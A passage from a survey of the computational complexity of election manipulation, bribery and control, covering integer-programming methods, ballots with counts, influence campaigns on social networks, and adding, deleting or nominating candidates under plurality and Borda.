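3. For every rival c, p's total is at least c's. Each total is the sum, over all rankings i, of the candidate's score in ranking i times (ri + xi).

In the eleven-voter example under Borda, a has 10 points, b has 12 and c has 11. The organiser wants a to win and may add two voters from a pool of one a > b > c voter and a million c > a > b voters. Adding x a > b > c voters and y c > a > b voters gives a 10 + 2x + y points, b 12 + x and c 11 + 2y. So a at least ties b if x + y is at least 2, and at least ties c if 2x − y is at least 1. Since x cannot exceed 1, the only solution is x = y = 1, which gives all three candidates 13 points. The number of c > a > b voters in the pool enters the calculation only as an upper limit on y.

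For deletion, ri − xi replaces ri + xi. For manipulation, the ui disappear and the xi must add up to the number of manipulators. For bribery, each ordered pair of rankings needs an unknown for the number of voters who switch from the first to the second, so four candidates give 24² = 576 unknowns. In all these programs the scores are only coefficients, so the same method works for plurality and Borda. With a fixed list of candidates and voters of equal weight, the number of distinct scores does not affect whether these problems are in P.

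Lenstra's algorithm treats the inequalities as the boundaries of a region with one dimension per unknown, and looks for a point in it with whole-number coordinates. A region that is wide in every direction must contain such a point. If the region is thin in some direction, any such points lie in a few parallel slices, and the algorithm searches each slice in the same way, with one dimension fewer.

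The number of slices multiplies at every level. In *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) give the best bound from this line of work as roughly d^(2.5d) times the length of the input for d unknowns. For 24 unknowns, the first factor is about 10^83, so Faliszewski and colleagues present Lenstra's theorem as a tool for classification, not a practical method. Commercial solvers work differently and can often handle thousands of unknowns, so the bound is a poor guide to how long the computation would take for a real four-candidate election.

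### The number of candidates as a parameter

The bound's one advantage is that the number of candidates affects only the first factor. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a parameter m if some algorithm solves it in time f(m) times a fixed power of the input length. Doubling the number of voters, n, doubles a running time of f(m)·n but multiplies a running time of n^24 by almost 17 million.

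The factor f(m) cannot be polynomial for the Borda rule unless P = NP, because Borda manipulation is NP-complete when the number of candidates can grow.

Yang (2014) and Xia (2014) independently extended the method to generalised scoring rules, whose winner depends only on the order of some running totals. Yang's *Election Attacks with Few Candidates* covers manipulation, bribery and 22 standard kinds of control. Xia's *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Integer Generalized Scoring Rules* covers most of the same problems and also finding the winner, which is itself NP-hard under some of these rules. Both researchers solve one integer program for each order of the totals that would elect p, so with t totals there can be about 3^(t²) programs. A positional scoring rule needs one program, because p only has to score at least as high as every rival.

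Yang defends the focus on few candidates by noting that, of 14 collections of real elections in the online library PrefLib, five contained only elections with fewer than ten candidates. Xia concludes that computational complexity may not be a strong barrier to these kinds of interference.

The argument fails for weighted voters because they are not interchangeable, and manipulation by weighted voters is NP-complete even under Borda with three candidates. Voters with different prices are not interchangeable either, but a voter's price stops mattering once the briber has paid it. Bredereck and colleagues use this to prove that bribery with prices is also fixed-parameter tractable, a question that had been open for nearly ten years.

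Suppose three voters share a ranking and have prices 1, 3 and 4. A briber who wants x of them takes the cheapest first, so one costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 8. In the program, only x must be a whole number. Each voter gets a helper unknown between 0 and 1, and the three helpers must add up to x. The cost is the sum of each helper times its voter's price. The helpers may be fractions because no fractional choice is cheaper than taking the x cheapest voters. Fractional unknowns don't count toward d, so they barely increase the bound. The same technique shows that adding or deleting weighted voters under k-approval is fixed-parameter tractable.

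Swap bribery is harder to fit into this scheme because each voter may set a separate price for every pair of candidates. In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, first presented in 2017, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) give each voter a small block of unknowns instead of grouping voters. A block contains every candidate's place on the voter's new ballot, with constraints that make these places a valid ranking and compute its price. The only constraints linking blocks compare p's total with each rival's. Such programs are called *n-fold* integer programs, and algorithms can solve them quickly even with very many blocks.

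Such an algorithm starts from one solution and improves it step by step. If the solution can be improved, some improvement changes only a few unknowns, and the algorithm can find it using a table of partial results. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2017), in *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications*, then used the simple structure of the blocks to get a faster method. Britta Dorn and Ildikó Schlotter's earlier algorithm, based on Lenstra's, required every swap to have the same price for every voter.

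| Method for swap bribery | Prices | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Lenstra's algorithm | all equal | 2^(2^O(m log m)) · log n |
| One block per voter | any | 2^O(m⁶ log m) · n³ |
| The faster block method | any | m^O(m²) · T³ · log n |

T is the number of voter types. The largest score affects the running time, so the last two rows assume that no score exceeds the number of candidates, which is true of Borda and k-approval. If the O's hide no constant factors, the parts that depend on m come to 2^10,000,000,000, 2^3,300,000 and 2^332 for ten candidates, and the last of these still has a hundred digits.

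### Ballots with counts

The last factor in two of these running times is the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in the number of voters. Many other algorithms for voting problems have running times that grow faster with n. The difference matters when a file stores an election as a list of distinct rankings, each with a count, as PrefLib does. An algorithm that handles voters one at a time then takes exponential time in the length of the input, because a count of a million adds only seven digits to the input.

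Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra studied which polynomial-time results still hold when identical votes are listed once with a count and the number of candidates is not fixed. They call this format "high-multiplicity", a term from scheduling. Nearly all of the results still hold, because a group of identical votes can be split, unlike a single weighted vote.

The classification of pure scoring rules for control by adding voters stays the same when identical ballots are listed once with a count. Under 3-approval, each useful ballot is an edge between two rivals with a capacity equal to its count, and matching algorithms can handle capacities. Under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), the flow network is unchanged except that its capacities have more digits.

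Under a rule such as (3, 2, 0, ..., 0), adding j voters who rank p first raises p from P points to P + 3j. Without overtaking p, a rival with A points can be second on at most (P + 3j − A)/2 of these ballots, rounded down, and on no more such ballots than the pool contains. The organiser needs a j, no larger than k, for which no rival starts above P + 3j and these limits add up to at least j. The algorithm can try every j when the ballots are listed one by one, but there may be far too many values to try when they are given as counts.

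Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra treat this as an integer program whose only unknown is j. The rounding and the limits are not strictly linear, but the problem is still easy. Among even values of j, and likewise among odd values, the amount by which the sum exceeds j never rises again once it has begun to fall. A binary search therefore finds a suitable j if there is one.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's table for manipulation under rules with few distinct values does not adapt in this way. With three values below first place and a million manipulators, the table can have a trillion entries for each rival.

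Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found no natural election problem that is in P when ballots are listed individually and NP-hard when identical ballots are grouped and counted. They constructed an artificial one, in which an organiser adds candidates and a candidate wins by getting exactly half of all approvals. Their one natural example of an increase in complexity is finding the winner under Kemeny's rule, which is already hard with listed ballots. With a list, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the winner using logarithmically many calls to a solver for NP problems. With counts, the problem is as hard as any that such an algorithm can solve using polynomially many calls.

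### Points in blocks of six

For manipulation, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replace the table with a method for the scheduling version of the problem. In this version, each rival is a machine with a deadline, each score is the length of a job, and no machine may have more than n jobs.

Suppose seven manipulators want p to beat rivals a, b and c under the rule (4, 3, 2, 0). They all rank p first, and p then wins only if they give a at most 20 points, b at most 15 and c none. In scheduling terms, they must place seven jobs of length 3 and seven of length 2. These total 35 points, so a must get exactly 20 and b exactly 15.

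We first ignore the limit on the number of jobs. Three 2s make six points, and so do two 3s. If we group a rival's jobs into these six-point blocks, at most two 2s and one 3 are left over, which total at most 7 points. For each rival, we can therefore reserve for blocks the largest multiple of six that is at least 7 below the deadline. This is 12 points for a and 6 for b, which makes room for three blocks in total and leaves 8 points for a and 9 for b.

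No leftover space exceeds 12 points, however large the coalition is. A small table can therefore list which numbers of 2s and 3s fit into these spaces, and the other jobs must form whole blocks. In this example, four 2s and three 3s fill the leftover spaces. The remaining three 2s make one block and the remaining four 3s make two, so everything fits. For m rivals, the method takes time proportional to m³ times the logarithm of the number of jobs. With other scores, the block size is their lowest common multiple. In Formula 1 this is 360, because p takes all the 25s and only the lower scores count towards the multiple.

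But the table might fill a's 8 spare points with four 2s and its 12 reserved points with four 3s, which would require eight places on seven ballots. A valid solution uses the same blocks and leftover jobs but divides the leftovers differently. If a takes 3 + 3 + 2 and b takes 3 + 2 + 2 + 2, and the blocks of 3s go to a and the block of 2s to b, each rival has seven places. Six manipulators then vote p > a > b > c and one votes p > b > a > c. Blocks of equal length are interchangeable in scheduling but not in this problem, because each manipulator has only one ballot.

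The limit matters only for rivals who can take more than 2n points, because n + 1 places worth at least 2 points each would add up to more than that. If there are at least three such rivals, the coalition can always succeed by giving all the 2s to one of them and splitting the 3s between two others. If there are only one or two, their numbers of 2s and 3s become separate unknowns in an integer program. The same program handles the other rivals by the block method, with unknowns that count how many rivals have each leftover space and fill it in each possible way. The number of unknowns is fixed, so Lenstra's theorem applies.

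The argument works for every pure rule with a fixed number of places worth more than zero. Manipulation with compact vote counts is therefore in P for baseball's award points and Formula 1's scale. Rules with two distinct values need only the earlier method of adding up the approvals that the rivals can take, which also works with large vote counts.

### The rules left out

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra do not cover every rule with a bounded number of distinct values. Their example of an uncovered rule gives 2 points to the top third of the ballot, 1 to the middle third and 0 to the rest, so the number of places worth points grows with the number of candidates. The number of rivals with room for many more points can then grow too, with no guarantee that they can absorb all the points. A program of fixed size therefore cannot have separate unknowns for each of these rivals.

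An n-fold program avoids this obstacle, because it allows any number of blocks. Give each rival a block with three unknowns, x2, x1 and x0, for the number of ballots on which it gets 2, 1 and 0 points. If the rival can take D points, its block has two constraints:

x2 + x1 + x0 = n

2·x2 + x1 ≤ D

The blocks share two more constraints. If the number of candidates m is divisible by three, the x2's of all rivals must add up to n·(m/3 − 1), since p takes one of the top places on every ballot, and their x1's must add up to n·m/3. The first constraint in each block is the limit that caused the trouble with blocks of six. As with the table, Hall's theorem shows that any solution corresponds to real ballots.

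Raymond Hemmecke, Shmuel Onn and Lyubov Romanchuk published a suitable algorithm for n-fold programs in 2013. Its running time is polynomial in the number of blocks and in the number of digits of the right-hand-side constants. It can grow faster than polynomially only in the size of a block, the number of shared constraints and the largest coefficient. For a pure rule with a bounded number of values, all three stay fixed as the election grows. Manipulation with counts is therefore in P for every such rule, including thirds. Nobody seems to have published this consequence for elections, although it takes only a few lines to derive.

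The methods come mostly from research on scheduling. Knop and Koutecký (2016), in *Scheduling meets n-fold Integer Programming*, used the same kind of program for machines of different speeds, without the limit of n jobs. *Exponentially faster fixed-parameter algorithms for high-multiplicity scheduling* (2022) reduces the factor L^O(K²) in the running time of Koutecký and Zink's algorithm to L^O(K). For Formula 1, again assuming no hidden constants, this reduces the 170-digit number to about 2,400 trillion. The extra constraint for elections could raise the exponent again.

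Rules that are not pure may still behave differently, because their scores can grow with the number of candidates. If the number of distinct scores is bounded, the n-fold method still takes polynomial time when the scores grow polynomially, but not when they grow exponentially. Koutecký and Zink prove that scheduling on machines of different speeds is NP-hard even with six job lengths if the lengths, speeds and job counts can all be very large numbers. Their proof chooses the lengths to suit each problem instance, whereas a voting rule fixes one score vector for each number of candidates, so the proof doesn't settle whether any such rule is hard to manipulate when votes are given as counts.

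## Influence spreading through a social network, 2019 to 2022

Unlike a briber, who pays for each ballot separately, a campaign on a social network can contact a few voters and count on them to persuade their friends, who may persuade others. Wilder and Vorobeychik (2017), in *Controlling Elections through Social Influence*, were the first to study which voters such a campaign should contact. They considered plurality elections in which every persuaded voter moves the campaign's candidate up by one place. Corò, Cruciani and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, extended the problem to all positional scoring rules and let strongly influenced voters move the candidate up several places.

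### How a message changes rankings

If voter u influences voter v, a link runs from u to v with a weight between 0 and 1. The weights of the links into a voter add up to at most 1. Each voter has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which measures their resistance to influence. The campaign knows the weights and everyone's rankings, but not the thresholds. It contacts at most B voters, who become active. Any other voter becomes active once the links into them from active voters have a total weight of at least their threshold. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos introduced this model of diffusion in 2003.

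When nobody new becomes active, the rankings change. Suppose a voter with threshold t ranks p in place r, and the links from the voter's active friends have total weight W. Then p rises by

α(r) · W / t

places, rounded down, but never beyond first place. Each candidate whom p passes drops one place. The number α(r), between 0 and 1, makes it possible to model some places as harder to climb from than others. If t is 0.2 and W is 0.6, p rises three places when α is 1 and one place when α is 0.5. An inactive voter has W below t, so p stays where it was.

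The election can use any scoring vector. The campaign maximises the expected change in the margin between candidate p's total and that of the strongest rival, who may be a different candidate before and after the message. Corò and colleagues use the change rather than the margin itself because a guarantee of, say, half the best possible margin means little when even the best margin is negative.

Finding the best voters to contact is NP-hard under every non-trivial scoring rule. With two candidates, these rules all coincide, and p gains a vote from every active voter who ranked it second (if α is 1). The problem therefore includes the NP-hard problem of reaching as many voters as possible.

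### Diminishing returns

A function of a set of contacts is *submodular* if adding a contact to a set increases the function's value by no more than adding it to any subset would. Suppose y's message reaches eight voters, five of whom x's message also reaches. Contacting y adds eight voters if the campaign has contacted no one else, but three if it has already contacted x.

For such functions, a greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. It starts with no contacts and repeatedly adds the one that raises the function most. At any point, adding all B contacts of the best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum, so by submodularity at least one of them would close at least 1/B of the gap alone. The greedy step does at least as well, so after B steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of its original size, which is less than 1/e.

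To apply this to elections, Corò and colleagues use a theorem by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos that removes the thresholds. Each voter instead chooses in advance at most one incoming link, each with probability equal to its weight. The set of voters connected to a contact through chosen links then has the same distribution as the set of active voters. For any fixed choice of links, the message reaches a fixed set of voters from each contact, and these sets overlap as in the example with x and y. The number of voters reached is therefore submodular, and so is its average over all choices of links.

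Under plurality, not every voter the message reaches will vote for p. If a voter ranks p in place r, p has to rise r − 1 places to get their vote, which requires t to be at most α(r)·W/(r − 1). A voter is active if t is at most W, so an active voter puts p first with probability α(r)/(r − 1). The expected increase in p's score is therefore a weighted count of the voters reached, with weights that depend only on where each voter ranks p. Non-negative weights preserve submodularity.

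### Why the scoring vector drops out

For other scoring rules, a reached voter moves p up by at least j places with probability α(r)/j. The table below gives the resulting average gain in points with five candidates and α = 1.

| p's place before | Plurality | 2-approval | 3-approval | Veto | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| 4th | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 11/6 |
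| 5th | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 25/12 |

In each row, the Borda entry is the sum of the other four, because Borda is a sum of k-approval rules. For any other scoring vector, the entry is a weighted sum of the same four columns, and the weights are the drops between consecutive scores. These drops are never negative, so p's expected score is submodular, as a sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights.

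Corò and colleagues reach the same result without the drops, by averaging over p's possible new places. Their formula for p's expected score has a slip because it counts only points from voters whom the message reaches. Its weights are the scores themselves, which would be non-negative even under a rule that gave more points to lower places. The correct weight for a move up from place r to place l is the score for l minus the score for r, which they use later for the margin. This difference is never negative because scores never increase down the ballot.

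The 2019 proof has a second gap, which affects networks with loops. It treats a voter's threshold as independent of which friends are active, but in a loop a friend may be active only because the voter is. Suppose α is 1/2 and a contact has a link of weight 1/2 to voter v, who ranks p second. Voter v and a friend w also influence each other, with weight 1 from v to w and 1/2 from w to v. With probability 1/2, v's threshold is at most 1/2, so v becomes active and activates w, which raises W to 1 and moves p to first place. In the version with chosen links, the message reaches v with probability 1/2 and v then changes with probability 1/2, so p moves to first place with probability only 1/4. The argument is sound for the version with chosen links, and for the original process on networks without loops.

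Where the 1 − 1/e guarantee is sound, it is the same for plurality, with two distinct values, and Borda, with m, because the scoring vector only changes how much each voter counts. Computing the expected number of active voters exactly is hard, so the algorithm estimates it by simulation. Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo (2020), in *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence*, therefore make the mild assumption that the drops between scores do not grow exponentially with the size of the network.

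### From p's score to the margin

The margin also depends on the rivals' votes, and it is not submodular. Suppose a and b have ten votes each under plurality, and one contact would win three of a's voters for p while another would win three of b's. Either contact alone improves the margin by three, since one rival still has ten votes. Both together improve it by nine, because p gains six votes and the strongest rival falls to seven. Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that the part of the objective that comes from the rivals' losses is NP-hard to approximate within any useful factor.

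Both groups therefore run the greedy algorithm on p's score alone, and they prove that it achieves at least (1/3)(1 − 1/e), or about 21%, of the best possible change in margin. Their proofs compare p's gain with the sum of three quantities: p's gain under the best campaign, that campaign's effect on the rival who is strongest after it, and its effect on the rival who is strongest after the greedy campaign. Neither rival can lose more than p gains, so p's gain is at least a third of the sum.

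Two quantities are enough, which improves the factor from a third to a half:

1. No rival gains points when p moves up, so the margin improves by at least p's gain.
2. On every ballot, p's gain equals the total loss of the candidates it passes. The rival who was strongest at the start therefore loses at most what p gains, and the margin improves by at most twice p's gain.
3. The greedy contacts give p at least 1 − 1/e of the gain from any other set of contacts, including the set that is best for the margin.

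The greedy algorithm achieves at least (1/2)(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible change in margin. Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues use a similar two-term bound for a different model of persuasion in *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (2019).

The factor of two reflects a weakness of the greedy algorithm. Suppose candidate a has 50 votes, p has 30 and b has 20. A contact who wins ten of a's voters for p closes the gap between p and a, while one who wins ten of b's voters only halves it. Both add ten points to p's score, so the algorithm ranks them equally.

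If the campaign wants p to lose, influenced voters move p down. Corò and colleagues reverse every ballot and replace the scoring rule with its dual, which turns this into the problem of helping p. They prove a guarantee of (1/2)(1 − 1/e) for making p lose, and the three-step argument gives the same factor with gains and losses exchanged.

The guarantee for helping candidate p holds because a message in p's favour never raises a rival's score, whereas an added ballot can.

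Wilder and Vorobeychik show that the probability of victory, which none of these guarantees covers, is NP-hard to approximate within any factor, even with two candidates. If every link is certain to work, this probability is either 0 or 1, so approximating it would be enough to find exactly how many voters the campaign can reach.

### Tests on four networks

Corò and colleagues simulated campaigns on a Facebook network with 2,888 users, instant messages among 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine, 1,461 co-authors in network science, and links between 1,224 political blogs. They drew the rankings and the influence weights at random. For each of ten sets of rankings they ran 20 simulations per setting, in 43,200 runs overall. With ten candidates and only five contacts, p won this often:

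| Network | Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Plurality | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| | Borda | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Irvine messages | Plurality | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| | Borda | 36% | 93% | 99% |
| Political blogs | Plurality | 41% | 97% | 100% |
| | Borda | 25% | 87% | 100% |
| Co-authors | Plurality | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| | Borda | 11% | 20% | 33% |

With random rankings, a candidate wins about one election in ten without any campaign, so the 11% for Borda in the last row is hardly an effect. The co-author network has 267 separate pieces, and messages cannot pass between them. The Facebook network, at the other extreme, is centred on ten users. With 15 contacts and α = 1, p's chance of winning in the co-author network rises to 97% under plurality and 66% under Borda.

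Borda resists the campaign slightly better than plurality in these tests, although the guarantee is the same for both. Much of the difference comes from the random rankings. With ten candidates and α = 1, reaching a voter adds 0.28 points on average to p's plurality score, and a candidate's score from one random ballot has a standard deviation of 0.3. Under Borda the figures are 1.93 and 2.87, so the message has less effect relative to the random differences between candidates.

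These simulations do not compare the greedy choice with the best one, but Wilder and Vorobeychik did so for their plurality model on the same four networks, using integer programming to find the optimum. With 25 to 100 contacts, the greedy algorithm achieved at least 98% of the optimal change in margin when there were two candidates. With five or ten candidates, it achieved at least 80% when the campaign wanted p to win and 73% when it wanted p to lose. These results are far better than the guarantees, but they also come from random rankings. In a real network, friends tend to vote alike, and a message that starts among p's supporters may mostly reach other supporters.

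### Electing several candidates

Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo consider parties with k candidates each, competing for k seats. A message for a party moves all its candidates up one place on the ballot of every voter it reaches. The campaign tries to win the party more seats, either in total or relative to the strongest opposing party.

Approximating either goal within any factor is NP-hard for every non-constant scoring vector. The reduction uses three parties and two seats, and the party wins both seats if the message reaches every voter and no seats if it misses even one. An algorithm that guaranteed any fraction of the best result would therefore decide whether B contacts can reach the whole network, which is NP-hard.

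The guarantees hold again if votes go to parties, with each party receiving the points of all its candidates. A party's total is again a weighted count of the voters reached, and the greedy algorithm achieves factors arbitrarily close to (1/3)(1 − 1/e) for helping a party and (1/2)(1 − 1/e) for harming it. In this model, whether approximation is possible depends on whether the campaign's goal is measured in points or seats, not on the scoring vector.

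### What the model leaves out

Corò and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign would have to estimate both the voters' preferences and their influence on one another. *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences* (Abouei Mehrizi, Cruciani and colleagues, 2019) studies a campaign that knows only the probability that each voter supports each candidate. An active voter becomes more likely to support p, by an amount that depends on the weight of their active friends. Approximating the best change in margin is then at least as hard as finding the k members of a network with the most links among them, a problem for which researchers expect no constant-factor algorithm. A constant-factor approximation is possible again if voters whose friends fail to activate them also shift a little towards p. In preliminary experiments, the difficulty did not appear outside specially constructed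 cases.

Castiglioni and colleagues object to models in which all contacts send the same message about one candidate. In their example, five voters who all influence one another choose among five candidates, and the campaign can contact two of the voters. The campaign's candidate, p, can at best tie for first place with two votes if both contacts send a message about the same candidate, but wins alone if one promotes p and the other attacks a rival. The paper also studies manipulation by whoever runs the network, who can hide or create links between users.

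Castiglioni and colleagues also object to how the model of Corò and colleagues treats stubborn voters. In that model, an active voter always has some chance of putting p first, even from last place, as long as α is above zero. Castiglioni and colleagues instead give each voter a numerical opinion of each candidate, which every news item raises or lowers by a fixed amount. If a voter needs two items before switching, the first doesn't change their vote without the second, so submodularity fails. Even with two candidates, the problem is then as hard to approximate as finding the k members with the most links among themselves.

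If there are at least three candidates and the budget is too small to win over the most reluctant voter, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best result unless P = NP. If the budget is large enough, a greedy algorithm guarantees some fraction of the best result, but that fraction can be small. It is about 5% when the budget is 20 items and the most reluctant voter needs five of them to be won over.

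Corò and colleagues call social influence a salient threat to elections, while Castiglioni and colleagues regard their hardness results as good news for democracy. Neither conclusion follows from the complexity results alone, because a mediocre plan may be enough to win, and an efficient algorithm is of little use if messages rarely persuade anyone. The simulation results depend heavily on how often messages persuade people. In the Irvine network, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 cut p's chance of winning under plurality from 98% to 40%.

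## Adding, removing and nominating candidates, 1992 to 2026

A campaign on a social network changes voters' ballots, whereas an organiser can change the list of candidates by persuading a spoiler to stand or by disqualifying a rival. Adding a voter adds one ballot's points to the totals, but adding a candidate inserts a name into every voter's ranking and lengthens the scoring vector. Removing a candidate shortens both the rankings and the vector.

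Removing one candidate from the eleven-voter example gives these totals:

| Candidate removed | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| none | a 5, b 4, c 2 | a 10, b 12, c 11 |
| a | b 6, c 5 | b 6, c 5 |
| b | a 5, c 6 | a 5, c 6 |
| c | a 5, b 6 | a 5, b 6 |

Under plurality, removing c makes b the winner, because both of c's supporters rank b second. Under Borda, b was already winning. Removing c lowers b's score by six points and a's by five, one point for each voter who ranks that candidate above c.

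The Borda totals change so regularly because each is a sum of votes won in head-to-head contests. Candidate b's 12 points are 6 votes won against a and 6 won against c. Removing c takes away the 6 won against c, however many other candidates are standing. Under plurality, removing c moves each of c's votes to the next remaining candidate on that voter's ballot, which depends on who else is still standing.

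### Spoilers under plurality

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987; journal version 1992) that, under plurality, choosing which candidates to add so that a preferred candidate wins alone is NP-complete.

The proof starts from the hitting set problem, which is to choose at most K elements so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. In the paper's example, there are five elements, K is 2, and the list has nine sets, which are all the possible triples except {1, 3, 4}. A pair of elements misses only the triple formed by the other three, so 2 and 5 are the only pair that hits every set on the list.

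The election starts with p, a leader r and a third candidate d, and each element is a candidate whom the organiser may add. There are 59 voters:

- 13 always vote for p, 12 for r and 15 for d.
- For each set, one voter ranks its three elements first and r next.
- For each element, one voter ranks it first and p next, and another ranks it first and r next.

| Elements added | p | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|
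| none | 18 | 26 | 15 |
| 2 and 5 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

Each added element takes one vote from p and one from r through the last group of voters, so only the set voters can close r's eight-vote lead, and all nine must leave r for p to finish ahead. Candidate d loses nothing, so p falls level with d as soon as the organiser adds a third element. This is the only limit on additions. Any set of spoilers that elects p therefore solves the puzzle, and the organiser's task is no easier if a larger set than necessary is acceptable.

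For deletion, Bartholdi and his co-authors use the puzzle in which q triples must contain every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a candidate with four supporters, whose second choices are p and the triple's three elements. Removing that candidate gives one vote to each of those four. The current winner has q − 1 votes, each element has q − 2 and p has none, and the organiser may remove q candidates. Candidate p needs q votes, so the organiser must remove q triples, and no element can gain two votes without catching p. Filler candidates stop p from picking up votes elsewhere. (The numbers work if q is at least 5.)

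Bartholdi and colleagues explain why control of candidates is hard under plurality while control of voters is easy. An added voter has the same effect whoever else the organiser adds, but the votes an added candidate takes can depend on which other candidates the organiser adds. Under the rule that elects only Condorcet winners, control of candidates is easy and control of voters is hard. Adding candidates can never turn the organiser's preferred candidate into a Condorcet winner, and an organiser who deletes candidates only has to remove everyone who beats the preferred candidate head-to-head. Control of voters is hard because an added voter affects every head-to-head contest at once.

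An organiser may also split the candidates into two groups and hold a preliminary round. Planning the split is NP-hard under plurality, and Bui and colleagues show that it cannot be approximated either, whatever quantity the organiser wants to minimise. In practice the number of possible candidates matters more than these hardness results, because with ten potential spoilers there are only 1,024 sets to try.

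### Candidate control under k-approval and Borda

Lin lists control by adding or deleting candidates as NP-complete for every k-approval and k-veto rule, including 2-approval and 2-veto, for which control by adding voters is easy.

Both problems are NP-hard for Borda too. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, give a reduction that uses the pairwise form of the scores. It starts from the dominating set problem, in which one must choose at most k dots of a graph so that every other dot has a line to a chosen one. If three dots form a row, 1–2–3, choosing dot 2 is enough. In the election, each dot has a rival r and a possible extra candidate s, and two voters:

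| Dot | One voter | The other voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2 > r3 > p > s1 > s2 > r1 | r1 > p > r3 > r2 |
| 2 | r1 > r3 > p > s1 > s2 > s3 > r2 | r2 > p > r3 > r1 |
| 3 | r1 > r2 > p > s2 > s3 > r3 | r3 > p > r2 > r1 |

Any s candidate that the table leaves out comes last. With no additions, p and the three rivals have 9 points each. For each rival, adding s2 puts a candidate between p and that rival on one ballot, so p finishes with 15 points and each rival with 14. Adding s1 instead leaves p tied with r3, because dot 1 has no line to dot 3.

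The reduction keeps the organiser's limit equal to k, so it also shows that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of added candidates. This means the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with that number. Zhou and colleagues prove the same for deleting candidates.

### Few voters and short ballots

A five-member hiring committee may have hundreds of applicants, and someone usually shortens the list before the vote. In *Elections with Few Voters*, Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) ask whether candidate control stays computationally hard when there are so few voters.

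| Rule | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | in P for any fixed number of voters, but the exponent probably depends on it | fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters |
| Veto, other k-approval and k-veto | in P for any fixed number of voters, but the exponent probably depends on it | the same |
| Borda | NP-hard with ten voters | NP-hard with ten voters |

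Here, having few distinct scores helps the organiser. Under 2-approval with five voters, at most ten candidates receive any points. An organiser never needs to add a candidate who receives none, so it is enough to try all sets of up to ten added candidates. Under Borda, even a candidate near the bottom of every ballot adds points to everyone ranked above, so no such limit exists.

Chen and colleagues also let the organiser delete candidates in bundles. For example, a committee that drops one applicant for having too few publications may have to drop everyone with fewer. Bundled deletion is NP-hard with a single voter under both plurality and Borda. To make p win, the organiser must delete every rival the voter ranks above p, and covering a list of rivals with as few bundles as possible is NP-complete.

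Zhou and colleagues consider Borda elections in which voters name at most t candidates. They use three scoring methods closely related to the untreated, modified and averaged counts described earlier. For all three, candidate control is easy if t is 1 and NP-hard for every fixed t of at least 2. It also remains W[2]-hard in the number of candidates added or deleted. The easy case differs from plurality with full rankings because each ballot names only one candidate, so if the organiser removes that candidate, the vote passes to nobody.

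For voter control with short ballots, they report hardness only for t ≥ 3. This seems to be wrong for deleting voters. If every ballot names exactly two candidates, the modified count is the rule (2, 1, 0, ..., 0), and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor had proved that deleting voters is NP-complete under that rule.

### Stopping one candidate

An organiser may only want to stop a candidate h from winning. *Anyone but Him*, which introduced this goal for control problems, proved that deleting candidates to achieve it is still NP-hard under plurality. Under Borda, the problem is in P for both adding and deleting candidates, and writing the scores as sums of pairwise counts gives a short algorithm.

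Pick a rival w who might overtake h. The lead of w over h is their head-to-head margin plus a fixed contribution from every other candidate c:

(voters who rank w > c > h) − (voters who rank h > c > w).

A candidate adds nothing to the lead on ballots that rank it above both of them or below both. In the eleven-voter example, a trails b by one vote head-to-head. Three voters rank a > c > b and four rank b > c > a, so c contributes −1, and a trails by two points in all. The organiser deletes the candidates with the most negative contributions, or adds those with the largest positive ones. Repeating this for every possible w shows whether the organiser can succeed.

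### Which member should a party nominate?

Political parties also change the list of candidates, since each usually nominates only one of its members. The Democrats replaced Joe Biden with Kamala Harris before the 2024 American presidential election, and Poland's Civic Platform replaced its nominee in 2020. Both replacements lost. *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?* (Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues, 2016) introduced two problems about such choices. In both problems, the candidates belong to parties, each party nominates exactly one, and the voters' rankings of all the candidates are known.

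- *Possible President* asks whether a party has a member who wins for some choice of nominees by the other parties.
- *Necessary President* asks whether a given nominee p wins whatever the other parties do.

Suppose a and b in the eleven-voter election belong to one party and c stands alone. Then c beats a by 6 to 5 but loses to b by the same margin, so c is a possible president but not a necessary one. If a and c formed a party instead, b would be a necessary president, because it beats both.

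A list of nominees against whom p loses is a short proof of a "no" answer to Necessary President. The class coNP consists of the problems whose "no" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, just as the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. If any coNP-complete problem were in P, all of NP would be too.

Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, proved that the problem is in P for Borda. Their algorithm looks for nominees who would make p lose, and it uses the same contributions as above, with p in place of h. In this example, p and w stand alone, one party chooses between a1 and a2, and another between b1 and b2:

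| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
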